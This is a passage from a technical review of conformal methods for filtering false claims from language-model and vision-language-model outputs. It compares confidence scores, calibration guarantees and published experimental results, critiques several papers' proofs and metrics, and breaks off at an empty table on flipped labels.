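That version, CFC-PAC, is meant to guard against an unlucky calibration set. It lowers the error level by a margin so that, with probability at least 1 − δ over calibration sets, the overall success rate reaches the target. Ye and colleagues call this conditional coverage, but the condition is on the calibration data and not on the question, so it protects no particular group. They ran the simulations with δ = 0.90, for which the theorem as stated guarantees a probability of only 10%. The proof also has a gap, because CFC-PAC adds a penalty for large coefficients to the regression, but the proof takes its average success rate from the theorem for unpenalized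 regression. Cherian and colleagues' more general theorem has an extra term for penalties, which can move the success rate away from the target.

Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) prove only the marginal guarantee in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, but their method needs no list of groups or hand-picked features. They turn each prompt into a vector of 32 numbers with a separate text-embedding model. A small neural network then learns from labelled responses how strict the filter needs to be for each kind of prompt. They divide the scores by the network's estimate and use fresh data to set one threshold for the rescaled scores.

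They tested the method on 300 long responses in each of eight categories, with claims labelled by GPT-4o and scored from the probabilities the model gave to its own words. These are the success rates for four of the categories with Google's Gemma-3-12B and a target of 80%:

| Category | One threshold | Adaptive | Separate threshold per category | Method of Cherian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
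| Artworks | 65.1% | 81.2% | 80.0% | 81.8% |
| Events | 74.0% | 77.7% | 79.4% | 82.8% |
| Biographies | 75.4% | 79.8% | 79.7% | 82.5% |
| Movies | 87.7% | 80.0% | 80.2% | 81.2% |

Over all eight categories, the average distance from the target fell from 6.45 points with one threshold to 0.85 with the adaptive method, and from 3.60 to 0.87 with Mistral-7B. Separate thresholds for each category did best, at 0.50 and 0.33 respectively, and they come with a proof for each category. They are both the simplest and the strongest method when a team knows which groups matter and has enough labels for each. The adaptive method is more useful when nobody knows the groups.

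The rates in the table are averages over 100 random splits, but a user has only one split. For a single category, the adaptive method's rate typically varied by five or six points between splits, compared with three to five for the single threshold. Much of this variation is test noise, because having only about 90 test responses per category would by itself produce a spread of four points. The adaptive method moved deletions to the categories that needed them but barely reduced the total. With Gemma, Rubashevskii and colleagues found that it removed 80.7% of correct claims, compared with 81.3% for the single threshold.

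### Learning a score without breaking the proof

Several of these methods learn from labelled examples, and reusing the calibration responses for this can lower the success rate on new responses. Suppose a team has 99 calibration responses and tries twenty prompts for eliciting stated confidence. All twenty work equally well, and their thresholds differ only by independent chance. If the team picks the prompt whose filter keeps the most text on those same 99 responses, it will tend to pick the one whose threshold came out too low. For a prompt chosen in advance, the success rate on new responses averages 90%, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The lowest of twenty such rates averages about 84%. Training a neural network with thousands of weights searches through far more than twenty candidates, so the success rate can fall much further.

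Splitting the labelled data solves this. The team learns the score on one part and sets the threshold on another. Given the first part, the learned score is a fixed function that treats the second part and new questions alike, so the rank argument applies as before. Rubashevskii and colleagues prove that their marginal guarantee holds however badly the network has learned. A bad network affects only the rates within categories and the amount of text kept. The quantile regression of Gibbs and colleagues needs no split, because it includes the new question in the fit on the same terms as the rest. But Cherian and colleagues still needed one because they learned their score and error levels beforehand.

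Vishwakarma and colleagues, for example, train a replacement score for multiple-choice questions. They use a three-layer neural network whose inputs are the model's raw scores for the options and its hidden state at the last word of the prompt. Training rewards small prediction sets and penalises any departure from 95% coverage. It also produces a threshold, but they warn that this may be biased because it is fitted to the same examples as the score. They discard it and set a new one on separate calibration data.

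They compared the learned score with the model's raw option scores in 27 combinations of model, dataset and number of options. In 17 of them, the learned score gave significantly smaller sets at similar coverage. For Gemma-2 choosing among 15 software tools, the average set shrank from 3.54 options to 1.77. In six other combinations the sets were smaller but coverage was significantly lower, and for Llama-3 on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, coverage fell to 92.4%. Splitting the data doesn't rule out such a result, because the guarantee is an average over calibration sets, and coverage can fall short with any single one.

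Splitting also does not spread the errors evenly. Training a score only to make sets small at a given overall coverage favors errors on the hardest questions, because covering the correct answer there takes the largest sets. Cherian and colleagues demonstrated this on simulated data with some cases far noisier than others. A score trained for overall coverage sometimes gave shorter intervals but had extremely poor coverage on the noisy cases. When they trained the score with the conditional method inside the training loop, coverage stayed close to the target throughout. The training objective of Vishwakarma and colleagues includes only overall coverage, so a team using such a score would need to check its performance on difficult questions separately.

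## Experiments with stated confidence and agreement between samples

The proofs bound the error rate for any score, so benchmark experiments mainly help measure how useful the output remains under the guarantee. At a fixed error level, researchers can count how many true claims survive the filter, how many responses are left empty, or how large the prediction sets are. A measured error rate close to the target mostly confirms that they implemented the method correctly. Experiments are needed to find how much text survives, but the result applies only to the model, questions and labels tested. A score that keeps half of GPT-4's claims about minor politicians might keep far fewer when another model answers legal questions.

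### Computing the two scores

Mohri and Hashimoto used a single prompt to have GPT-4 split a response into claims and state its confidence in each as a number between 0 and 1. The prompt reserved 1 for obvious facts, such as the earth being round, and 0 for claims so obscure that hardly anyone could know them, such as the birthday of a little-known person. The number therefore partly measures how widely known a fact is. A correct birth date for a minor politician should score low even if GPT-4 has learned it. The score can still rank claims well if obscure claims are more often false, but it's hard to interpret as a degree of belief.

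Agreement between samples is harder to measure, because two biographies can make the same claim in different words. GPT-4 wrote five more responses to each question at temperature 1, which leaves the model's word probabilities unmodified. It compared every claim with every extra response and marked whether the response supported the claim (1), contradicted it (−1) or was unrelated to it (0). Mohri and Hashimoto describe the score as the number of extra responses in which the claim appears. Adding up the marks instead ranks a contradicted claim below one that the other responses don't mention.

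A true claim's agreement score falls when other samples omit it. A minor but accurate detail might appear in only one of six biographies because the other five covered something else. Short answers avoid this problem, since every sample has to answer the same question, and a program can count matching answers.

### GPT-4 filtering its own claims

Mohri and Hashimoto introduced claim filtering and tested it with GPT-4, which wrote the responses, split them into claims, scored the claims and merged those that survived. They took the first 50 inputs from each of three collections: FActScore (requests for biographies), Natural Questions (real Google searches) and MATH (competition problems). For MATH, each step of the solution counted as a claim. They labelled the claims themselves with the help of Google, because they had found extensive errors in earlier labels by crowd workers. They finished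 labelling before running any experiment, and they counted subjective claims as true.

They compared the two self-assessment scores with a random score, a score based on the order of claims, and an "oracle" that used the labels themselves and so marked the best possible result. They found agreement, with stated confidence as the tie-breaker, particularly promising. These are its approximate results:

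| Questions | Fully correct before filtering | Fully correct after filtering | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 25–30% | 80% | half |
| Natural Questions | 78% | 93% | a quarter |
| MATH | 75% | 90% | a tenth |

The random score would also have achieved the rise in correctness, so the finding is in the last column. For biographies, the filter removed about half of the claims from most responses, rather than reaching its target by returning some responses whole and emptying the rest.

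One MATH problem was to compute i⁵ + i⁻²⁵ + i⁴⁵. GPT-4 evaluated the middle term as i instead of −i and got the wrong total. The filter removed that step and kept the other two, so the reader had to work out the middle term. GPT-4 also wrote a detailed biography of an athlete, and the filter removed so much of it that the system returned only a statement of uncertainty and a recommendation to use a search engine.

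Fifty responses per collection is a small sample. A gain of 15 points on Natural Questions amounts to seven or eight responses. To check the guarantee, Mohri and Hashimoto split each collection in half 1,000 times, setting the threshold on 25 responses and testing it on the other 25. The average success rate followed the target closely, but the rate on single splits had a standard deviation of about 9 points. With samples this small, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of roughly 7 points at a 90% target and 11 at an 80% target. Campos and colleagues suggest about 1,000 calibration examples for most purposes.

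Mohri and Hashimoto also tried a looser target that allowed a response to contain some false claims. The minimum share of true claims was 70% for biographies, 90% for Natural Questions and 80% for MATH. The filter removed fewer claims under this target, but they describe the gain as small.

### Agreement in place of the model's probabilities

Companies often sell access to a model's text without the probabilities behind it. Su, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *API Is Enough*, built prediction sets for such models from repeated sampling alone. They calculate that estimating an answer's probability from how often it comes up takes 9,604 samples to get within one percentage point at 95% confidence. Since calibration uses only the order of the scores, they use a rough count from far fewer samples, such as 30.

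Rough counts produce many ties, which they break with two further terms. With the sign reversed, so that a higher score means a more trustworthy answer, their score is

frequency − λ₁ · entropy + λ₂ · similarity.

Entropy measures how scattered the samples are for a question, from 0 if they all agree to 1 if they all differ. Suppose an answer comes up four times in ten. If the other six samples are split evenly between two answers, the entropy is 0.47, but if they give six different answers, it is 0.76 and the score falls. Similarity measures how close an answer is in meaning to the most frequent answer, which separates equally frequent answers to the same question. This helps if the most frequent answer is right, but if it is wrong, similarity favors answers that resemble the error.

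Su and colleagues tested the score on TriviaQA and on WebQuestions, a set of questions that people typed into a search engine. Meta's Llama-2-13B wrote the answers. Because that model's probabilities are available, they could compare their sets with ones built from probabilities, both by ordinary split conformal prediction and by the method of Quach and colleagues. The table gives the average number of answers per set:

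| Questions and error level | Agreement-based score | Split conformal with probabilities | Method of Quach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 20% | 2.19 | 2.25 | 2.29 |
| TriviaQA, 25% | 1.43 | 1.59 | 1.55 |
| TriviaQA, 30% | 1.08 | 1.21 | 1.28 |
| WebQuestions, 35% | 5.33 | 4.61 | 4.54 |
| WebQuestions, 40% | 2.68 | 3.01 | 2.86 |
| WebQuestions, 50% | 1.06 | 1.39 | 1.27 |

Sampling alone did slightly better than the probabilities in five of the six rows and clearly worse in the fourth. So a user who can't see a model's probabilities loses little, at least with this model and short answers. But the error levels are much higher than the 10% that a hospital might want, probably in part because of the sampling floor.

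The procedure also does not quite match its proof. Su and colleagues set the thresholds on the calibration questions, then chose λ₁ and λ₂ using separate validation questions. Since the validation results depend on those thresholds, the choice of score depends on the calibration answers. The effect seems negligible here, because test coverage reached the target at every error level they report for Llama-2-13B.

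### Calibration without correctness labels

Su and colleagues still need the correct answer to every calibration question. Pang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Conformal Inference*, study what calibration can guarantee without correct answers. They sample a pool of n responses to each question and turn each response into a vector with a small, separate text encoder. A response scores high if its vector points in a similar direction to the others. If every vector has length 1, the score is the square root of the sum of squared cosines between a response and every response in its pool, including itself. The score is 1 if the response is unrelated to the rest and √n if it is identical to all of them.

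The rank argument then applies to the model's responses without using any correct answers. A new response passes the threshold with probability at least 1 − α, so the filter discards at most a share α of ordinary responses. This guarantee concerns how typical a response is and does not limit how many of the passing responses are false.

To connect typicality with truth, Pang and colleagues add a step they call conformal alignment. For each calibration question, they measure how far each response is from the reference answers, then find the lowest level of strictness at which the worst responses kept are better, by a set margin, than the worst responses discarded. They use a high quantile of these levels as the setting for new questions. The filter therefore needs labels only for calibration.

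The proof requires that a question which meets the condition at one level of strictness also meets it at every higher level. Pang and colleagues say that this follows because a stricter filter keeps fewer responses. That reason is not enough if "the worst responses" means an average over several of them, because discarding a good response can raise the average error among those kept, and the condition may then fail. The share of false claims causes the same problem in conformal risk control.

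Pang and colleagues tested the filter on four sets of questions and two variations. The responses it kept were closer to the references on average, but each pool mixed ordinary answers with answers steered towards a standard form and deliberately noisy ones, so some of the improvement may come from discarding planted noise. Coverage was usually close to the target, but on NQ-Open, a set of short factual questions, it averaged 89.0% against a target of 95%. Pang and colleagues attribute this shortfall to small pools of nearly identical responses, which produced ties.

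### Errors that every sample repeats

Agreement between samples works as a score because a model's guesses vary. If a model is unsure of a birth year, it may write 1941 in one response and 1943 in the next. If a false claim has a 50% chance of appearing in each of five new samples, it will appear in all five only 3% of the time. But if the model has learned the wrong year and repeats it with probability 95%, that year will appear in all five 77% of the time.

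*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines self-consistent errors as those where the model gives the same incorrect response across many random samples. It reports that inconsistent errors become much rarer as models get larger, while self-consistent errors stay about as frequent or increase. All four types of detection method in the study had significant difficulty detecting self-consistent errors.

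An invented example shows what this would do to claim filtering. Suppose every response has five independent claims. A small model gets 20% of its claims wrong and a large one 8%, but for both, 5% of all claims are errors that every sample repeats. Assume the agreement score catches all the other errors. If the filter keeps every unanimous claim, 0.95⁵, or 77%, of responses are free of error with either model. To reach 90%, the filter has to delete some unanimous claims, but they all have the same agreement score. Breaking ties at random would let it keep about 42% of them, true and false alike. Without a tie-breaker, it would have to delete every claim. The filter therefore has to be equally strict with both models' unanimous claims, even though the large model makes less than half as many errors.

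Stated confidence could break these ties better than chance only if it were lower for self-consistent errors than for correct answers. *Too Consistent to Detect* observes that different models often make different self-consistent errors. Evidence from a second model significantly improved detection of such errors across three model families.

### Comparing ways to ask for confidence

*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has the broadest comparison of scores for claim filtering. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up relevant texts and puts them in the model's prompt. Chen and colleagues assume the lookup always succeeds, so each question comes with a suitable reference. For 601 FActScore biographies, the reference is the person's Wikipedia page. For 1,000 questions from the Natural Questions dataset, it is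 a long answer from the dataset. For 1,050 MATH problems, it is a summary that OpenAI's gpt-5-nano wrote of the mathematics needed, without the solution.

In most of the scorer comparisons, gpt-5-nano also wrote the responses. It split them into claims, labelled the claims against the reference and merged those left after filtering. The confidence ratings came from 13 open models in four families (Qwen3, Llama 3, SmolLM2 and gpt-oss), ranging from 135 million to 117 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues varied the prompt in several ways and set targets between 75% and 95%.

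Numeric ratings between 0 and 1 consistently beat yes/no verdicts, and the advantage was larger on MATH. The mechanics of the threshold suggest one reason. Suppose 15% of calibration responses contain a false claim that the scorer calls true, and α is 10%. The threshold then has to lie above "true", and since no higher rating exists, the filter deletes everything. A numeric scale leaves room for a threshold between the claims the model is sure of and those it merely leans towards. (The yes/no probability also avoids this problem, because it preserves the model's hesitation between the two words.)

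Averaging five ratings of the same claim helped throughout. It smooths out random variation and creates intermediate values, so five yes/no verdicts give six possible scores instead of two. Asking the model to reason step by step before rating the claim, or to highlight supporting evidence, helped only some models, and only at some targets.

With Qwen3-4B on MATH, giving the scorer the reference let the filter keep more true claims at every target and leave fewer responses empty at the stricter ones. Chen and colleagues found similar benefits with three other scorers and on the other two datasets, though the size of the gain varied.

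Larger scorers were not reliably better. Llama 3 models improved with size on the biographies, SmolLM2 models showed no clear pattern, and in the Qwen3 family the smallest model sometimes beat much larger ones. On all three datasets, at a 95% target, Qwen3-0.6B left as many responses with enough correct information as Qwen3-32B did. This doesn't necessarily mean the small model judges claims equally well, because every scorer kept few true claims at high targets, which leaves little room for differences to show.

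### A small model that compares texts

Chen and colleagues also tried scores from entailment models, which are small networks trained to predict whether one text supports another. One version compared each claim with the whole reference, and two others compared it with each sentence of the reference separately. The stricter of these two accepted a claim only if at least one sentence supported it and none contradicted it. The other averaged the results over the sentences that either supported or contradicted the claim.

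On the biographies, the whole-document version matched or beat the confidence ratings of every language model in the comparison. It runs on DeBERTa, a network with 184 million parameters. Chen and colleagues say it uses over 100 times less computation, but for a single call they estimate about 29 times less than gpt-oss-20b and 67 times less than Qwen3-8B. They may have reached the higher figure by counting five ratings per claim, to be averaged, which would raise both ratios above 100.

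The result is less surprising because a claim counted as true if the reference supported it, which is the relation an entailment model learns to recognise. On MATH, where the reference contained general background that might not directly support a correct step, the confidence ratings kept more true claims and left fewer responses empty. An entailment model needs a reference to check claims against, so the comparison doesn't show that it could replace self-assessment when no reference is available.

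The labels are also uncertain. When two graduate students labelled 200 of the biography claims, gpt-5-nano agreed with one on 76.5% and with the other on 77.0%, while the students agreed with each other on 73.0%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model is about as reliable as a single person. But a 90% guarantee is relative to these labels, and a human reader would dispute almost a quarter of them.

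### Measuring empty and sufficient responses

Because empty responses count as successes, Chen and colleagues also report the share of responses that keep at least one claim (the non-empty rate) and the share of non-empty responses that contain no errors (non-vacuous empirical factuality).

A response can also be true and still not answer the question. Chen and colleagues therefore had gpt-5-nano judge whether each filtered response contained enough correct information, according to the reference, to infer the answer. Sufficient correctness is the share of responses that did. Because it depends on the original responses as well as the filter, they also calculate conditional sufficient correctness, which is the number of sufficient responses after filtering divided by the number before. If 80 of 100 responses are sufficient before filtering and 40 are afterwards, sufficient correctness is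 40% and conditional sufficient correctness is 50%.

Chen and colleagues report that the conditional measure consistently matched or exceeded the unconditional one, and for some models they take this as a sign that filtering largely preserves useful content. But the conditional measure can never be the lower of the two, because they have the same numerator and its denominator is never larger. The same pattern would appear if the filter ruined nine good responses in ten. To judge how well filtering preserves useful content, readers need the value of the conditional measure itself, which is the share of good responses that survived.

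Overall, they found that filters left many responses empty or uninformative at high targets, even though the references contained the answers. (They also tested calibration data that did not match the questions in use, and error rates then often exceeded the target.)

### Scorers that did not write the answer

In many of these results, one model assesses another model's claims rather than its own, as when Qwen3-4B rates a claim that gpt-5-nano wrote. The findings about scorer size and the benefit of references come from such pairings. They are useful for designing a filter, but they don't show how well gpt-5-nano can recognise its own errors.

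In a later experiment on the biographies, Chen and colleagues did have gpt-oss-20b rate its own claims, and they compared its ratings with Qwen3-8B's ratings of the same responses. Using the self-ratings kept more true claims and more sufficient responses, particularly at moderate targets. A model may have some advantage in judging its own text, or gpt-oss-20b may simply be better at judging any text. Having each model rate both models' responses would help to separate these explanations.

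Even in that experiment, the scorer had the Wikipedia page in its prompt. A model that knows nothing about a person can still check a biography against such a page, so the rating measures reading comprehension as much as knowledge. In Mohri and Hashimoto's experiment, GPT-4 scored its own claims without such a page, so their 150 labelled responses remain more direct evidence about that harder task.

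## Experiments in which the model judges its own claims true or false

The yes/no probability measures a model's judgment of its own claim. It requires one extra question per claim and no extra samples. It can take almost any value between 0 and 1, so ties are much rarer than with sample counts or stated confidence.

### Early results and later ones

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, developed this score at Anthropic under the name P(True). They gave a model a question and a proposed answer, offered it the labels "True" and "False", and read the probability it assigned to each. Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated when the proposed answers came from existing multiple-choice tests. It was worse at judging its own answers, which are what a filter based on self-assessment always has to judge. Without worked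 examples in the prompt, P(True) for these answers was usually close to 50%. Models of every size were also better at telling right answers from wrong ones when smaller models had written them. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers may be close to the limit of what it rates as plausible.

Worked examples in the prompt mainly improved calibration, not AUROC, so a conformal filter would gain little from them. Showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them improved its judgement more on short answers than on code and mathematics problems. This method in effect combines the yes/no probability with agreement between samples.

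Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. After training on TriviaQA, the 52-billion-parameter model's predictions had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions but only 0.606 on Lambada, a word-prediction task. Adding Lambada and two other tasks to the training raised the Lambada AUROC to 0.853. The model's prediction is a single score for the whole question, so it can't rank the claims within a response, but it could help set a threshold that varies with the question.

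Results vary widely across later studies of the yes/no probability. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports high AUROCs on 99 trivia questions. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, compared the yes/no probability with the average log-probability of the words in the chosen answer, using questions about science (ARC-Challenge) and common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) tested three models on questions about data tables and found AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.61.

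| Questions | Model | AUROC of yes/no probability | AUROC of alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Sonnet | 0.959 | 0.937 (stated confidence) |
| TriviaQA | DeepSeek | 0.920 | 0.956 (stated confidence) |
| ARC-Challenge | Qwen-7B | 0.886 | 0.555 (word probabilities) |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen-7B | 0.667 | 0.593 (word probabilities) |
| TruthfulQA | TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.363 | 0.562 (word probabilities) |
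| Tables of data | Gemini | 0.507 | 0.812 (stated confidence) |

The trivia results depend on very few errors. DeepSeek answered 90.9% of its 99 questions correctly, so its AUROC depends on how it scored nine wrong answers. TinyLlama's AUROC of 0.363 shows a real reversal, with wrong answers tending to rank above right ones. On TruthfulQA, Phalod raised the AUROC of a small Qwen model from 0.548 to 0.620 by wording the self-assessment question as an audit of the answer. Summing the log-probabilities of the answer's words instead of averaging them often gave a stronger alternative to self-assessment than the one in the table, and it doesn't require asking the model a second question.

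If self-assessment relied on a model's private access to its own certainty, each model should be the best judge of its own answers. Kadavath and colleagues found a small effect of this kind when they trained two models to predict what each of them knew. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to judge both models' answers to exam questions and found no such effect. Qwen judged Llama's answers better than Llama did. On that evidence, a team choosing a scorer should care more about how well a model judges answers than about whether it wrote them.

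### Checking claims against an image

Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas (2026), in *IntroConformal*, use the yes/no probability to filter claims from vision-language models, which write text about images. The model sees the image again, along with one claim, and a prompt asks whether the claim is true. The score is

S = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)).

The division removes the probability the model puts on other words. If "Yes" has probability 0.6 and "No" has 0.2, the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. Because the prompt includes the image, the score measures how well the model checks a claim against evidence, as in the experiments where Chen and colleagues supplied a Wikipedia page.

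Five models described 500 everyday photographs. Two of them, LLaVA-1.5 and Phi-3.5-Vision, also described 516 pictures of particular birds, dogs and cars, and 500 scanned invoices. Each task used 400 images for calibration and the rest for testing. For the photographs, Atabuzzaman and colleagues reused GPT-4o's labels of the claims, which had an agreement coefficient of 0.85 with human raters on a sample. For the other two tasks, they used GPT-5.4 to label the claims, and one person who reviewed 372 of its labels agreed with 86%.

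The photographs and their labels come from *Towards Statistical Factuality Guarantee for Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which applied claim filtering to image descriptions using a method called ConfLVLM. Li and colleagues compared scores from the model's word probabilities with scores from small external networks that measure how well a text matches an image. One of these networks, CLIP, let the filter keep more of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions, but had little or no advantage with other models. Specialised networks did better than word probabilities on chest X-rays and invoices. Li and colleagues never asked a model to judge its own claims, so their results don't show how well the yes/no probability works as a score.

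Atabuzzaman and colleagues compared four scores. The first came from CLIP, the external checker in all three tasks, even for invoices, where Li and colleagues had used LayoutLMv3, a network built for documents. The second was the average log-probability of the claim's words. The third used hidden states (a later section covers other scores of that kind) to measure how much the model's representation of the claim changes late in processing, on the theory that false claims shift more. It is the cosine between the average vector over the last four layers and the average over the eight layers before them. The fourth was the yes/no probability.

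| Task and model | AUROC: CLIP | AUROC: word probability | AUROC: hidden states | AUROC: yes/no | Empty: CLIP | Empty: yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes, LLaVA-1.5 | 0.631 | 0.611 | 0.556 | 0.819 | 57% | 25% |
| Scenes, Phi-3.5 | 0.523 | 0.555 | 0.576 | 0.763 | 65% | 23% |
| Scenes, Llama-3.2 | 0.519 | 0.531 | 0.488 | 0.716 | 51% | 13% |
| Scenes, Qwen2.5-VL | 0.512 | 0.579 | 0.527 | 0.739 | 42% | 0% |
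| Scenes, Qwen3-VL | 0.516 | 0.605 | 0.566 | 0.699 | 30% | 0% |
| Birds, dogs, cars, LLaVA-1.5 | 0.655 | 0.652 | 0.536 | 0.765 | 61% | 78% |
| Birds, dogs, cars, Phi-3.5 | 0.536 | 0.583 | 0.530 | 0.770 | 63% | 8% |
| Invoices, LLaVA-1.5 | 0.631 | 0.493 | 0.575 | 0.728 | 77% | 40% |
| Invoices, Phi-3.5 | 0.597 | 0.537 | 0.530 | 0.677 | 68% | 53% |

The yes/no probability ranked claims best in all nine rows, and in eight of them it left fewer responses empty than CLIP did. The exception is LLaVA-1.5 on birds, dogs and cars, where the yes/no score left 78% of responses empty and CLIP left 61%, even though CLIP had the lower AUROC. AUROC is only a rough guide to abstention, and in this case the filter was also stricter than necessary, since the average share of false claims on the test images was 0.3%, far below the limit. The task alone doesn't explain the exception, because with Phi-3.5 the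 yes/no score left fewer responses empty than CLIP on the same pictures.

### How a 10% target becomes a 17% guarantee

Atabuzzaman and colleagues define the loss for a response as the share of kept claims that are false, or zero if the response is empty. Deleting a true claim can raise this share, so the simple form of conformal risk control doesn't apply. Instead, they test each candidate threshold separately, as Quach and colleagues do, using the method Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in *Learn then Test* (2021). They correct for the number of tests, so with probability at least 1 − δ, every threshold that passes meets the target. The user can then choose the passing threshold that keeps the most text.

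Atabuzzaman and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality for the tests. For a single threshold, the true average loss exceeds the observed average by more than x with probability at most exp(−2nx²). Setting this probability equal to δ gives the safety margin:

x = √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) = √(2.303 / 800) ≈ 0.054, with n = 400 and δ = 0.1.

A threshold therefore passes at a target of 10% if its observed loss is at most 4.6%.

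This margin is too small for someone who tries many thresholds and keeps the most lenient one that passes, because that threshold is likely to have passed partly by luck. With up to 50 claims per response, 400 responses can supply 20,000 thresholds. The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of tests, which raises the margin to √(ln(200,000) / 800), or about 0.124. Atabuzzaman and colleagues keep the cut-off of 4.6% and acknowledge that this weakens the nominal 10% guarantee to 17% (0.046 + 0.124 = 0.170).

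400 images can't support a corrected 10% guarantee with this inequality, because the margin alone is larger than 10%. For users who want their target respected exactly, the algorithm in the paper's appendix first subtracts the correction from the target. Here that leaves 3%, less than the single-threshold margin of 5.4%, so no threshold could pass even if the calibration responses contained no false claims.

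The margin also explains why abstention on the photographs fell sharply between 100 and 200 images when they varied the calibration set from 50 to 400. Even without the correction for multiple tests, the margin is 0.152 with 50 images and 0.107 with 100. Both exceed the 10% target, so the rule as they state it can't accept any threshold with fewer than 116 images. The low error rates at the smallest sizes are therefore poor evidence that the score is good.

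A sharper test would recover most of what is lost to the correction. *Learn then Test* recommends a bound that is tighter when the loss is near zero, because averages vary less there. With that bound, a threshold with an observed loss of 3.5% qualifies for a 10% guarantee even after correction for 20,000 tests.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe fixed sequence testing, which needs no correction for testing multiple thresholds. The user tests thresholds in an order chosen without looking at the calibration data and stops at the first failure. The procedure can accept a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. For claim filtering, the natural order is from strict to lenient, because a very strict filter returns mostly empty responses and so has a loss near zero. If Atabuzzaman and colleagues had tested thresholds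 in this order and stopped at the first failure, the same 4.6% cut-off would have given a true 10% guarantee, though possibly at a stricter threshold.

### Thresholds taken from the calibration scores

The proof by Atabuzzaman and colleagues has a gap. They use the scores of the calibration claims as thresholds, so the list of thresholds depends on the same data as the tests, whereas the tests in *Learn then Test* assume a list fixed in advance. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't cover a threshold chosen this way, and the Bonferroni correction doesn't fix the problem because it adjusts only for the number of tests.

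The gap is easy to close. Each threshold on the list is the score of a claim from one calibration image, and the other 399 images are independent of it, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to the average loss over those 399. Repeating this for all 20,000 possible thresholds and allowing for the missing image raises the guaranteed level by about 0.03 percentage points, which leaves it at 17.0% after rounding. A fixed grid would be simpler and give a better guarantee. With 100 evenly spaced values between 0 and 1, the corrected margin is 0.093, and the guarantee at the same cut-off is about 14%.

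The hidden-state score has a similar problem. Atabuzzaman and colleagues compared two choices of layers on the calibration images, adopted one, and then set the threshold on the same images. The choice affected performance. For Phi-3.5 on invoices, the AUROC was 0.628 with the rejected layers and 0.530 with the adopted ones. They rejected the other layers because those ranked false claims above true ones in one of the six settings compared. The effect on the guarantee is small, since counting both versions as candidates only doubles the number of tests.

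### Error rates among answered responses

The guarantee limits the average share of false claims per response to 17%, counting empty responses as zero. Atabuzzaman and colleagues are therefore not quite right to describe it as meaning that at least 83% of kept claims are true in expectation. With LLaVA-1.5 on photographs, the average was 5.4% and 25% of responses were empty, so the responses that weren't empty contained 0.054/0.75, or about 7%, false claims on average. At the same abstention rate, the guarantee would allow 0.17/0.75, or about 23%.

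The published figure for CLIP is 0.102 with 57% of responses empty, which gives 0.102/0.43, or 24%. This seems to make CLIP more than three times as bad, but the two figures measure different things. The 0.102 comes from Li and colleagues, who used it for the share of responses with at least one false claim. Atabuzzaman and colleagues list it beside their own average share of false claims under the single heading of risk. (The abstract of the ConfLVLM paper has a related slip: Li and colleagues describe a fall from 87.8% to 10.0% as a fall in the error rate of claims, but these are also shares of responses.)

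A fair comparison is possible because Atabuzzaman and colleagues separately report that 91% of responses had no false claims after filtering with the yes/no score. If this counts empty responses as correct, as the 90% for CLIP does, the results per 100 photographs are:

| Result | Yes/no probability | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Empty response | 25 | 57 |
| Answered, no false claims | 66 | 33 |
| Answered, at least one false claim | 9 | 10 |
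| Error rate among answered responses | 12% | 24% |

The two filters had similar overall success rates, 91% and 90%, but the yes/no filter was much more useful because it returned twice as many error-free descriptions as the CLIP filter. In Li and colleagues' test, Woodpecker, a tool that uses other models to correct image descriptions, left 41% of responses free of error. If Woodpecker never returned an empty response, it supplied more error-free descriptions than the CLIP filter, although its overall success rate was less than half as high.

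A filter with a weak score can meet the guarantee and still have a much higher loss on the responses it doesn't leave empty. On LLaVA-1.5's invoices, the filter based on word probabilities had an average loss of 0.070, well within the limit, but left 92% of responses empty. In the other eight responses, an average of 88% of the kept claims were false (0.070/0.08). Likewise, the filter based on hidden states left 91% of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions of birds, dogs and cars empty, and in the rest about 58% of the kept claims were false. These figures come from only eight and about ten responses, but in both cases the filter met its target mainly by leaving responses empty.

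### What the filter removes

For LLaVA-1.5 on photographs, Atabuzzaman and colleagues report a true positive rate of 0.974 and a precision of 0.414. A true positive here is a false claim that the filter catches. Li and colleagues' figures confirm this reading of the true positive rate, since a filter that removed 10% of claims at random scored 0.104. Precision is therefore the share of removed claims that were false, so 59% of the claims removed by the yes/no filter were true. For CLIP, it was 66%.

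The share of removed claims that were true was higher for models that made fewer mistakes, at 82% for Llama-3.2's descriptions and 88% for Qwen3-VL's. This filter never emptied a Qwen3-VL response, so a low abstention rate doesn't mean that little accurate text was lost.

The random filter's results imply that about a third of LLaVA-1.5's claims were false. By a rough estimate based on that share, the yes/no filter kept about a third of the true claims and CLIP kept about a tenth.

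The threshold of 0.940 was strict enough to remove a true claim from one of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions. The model correctly mentioned a wine glass on a table with a pizza, but it gave the claim a score of 0.927, so the filter removed it. For a photograph of three baseball players, the same threshold removed the only false claim, that each player was holding a bat, which scored 0.619. It kept all four true claims, which scored between 0.947 and 0.972.

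### Wrong labels and other limits

Since models supplied the labels, Atabuzzaman and colleagues tested what happens when some are wrong. They flipped a random share of LLaVA-1.5's calibration labels, set the threshold again, and measured the loss on test images with the original labels:

| Labels flipped | Threshold | Average loss | Empty responses |
|---|---|---|---|
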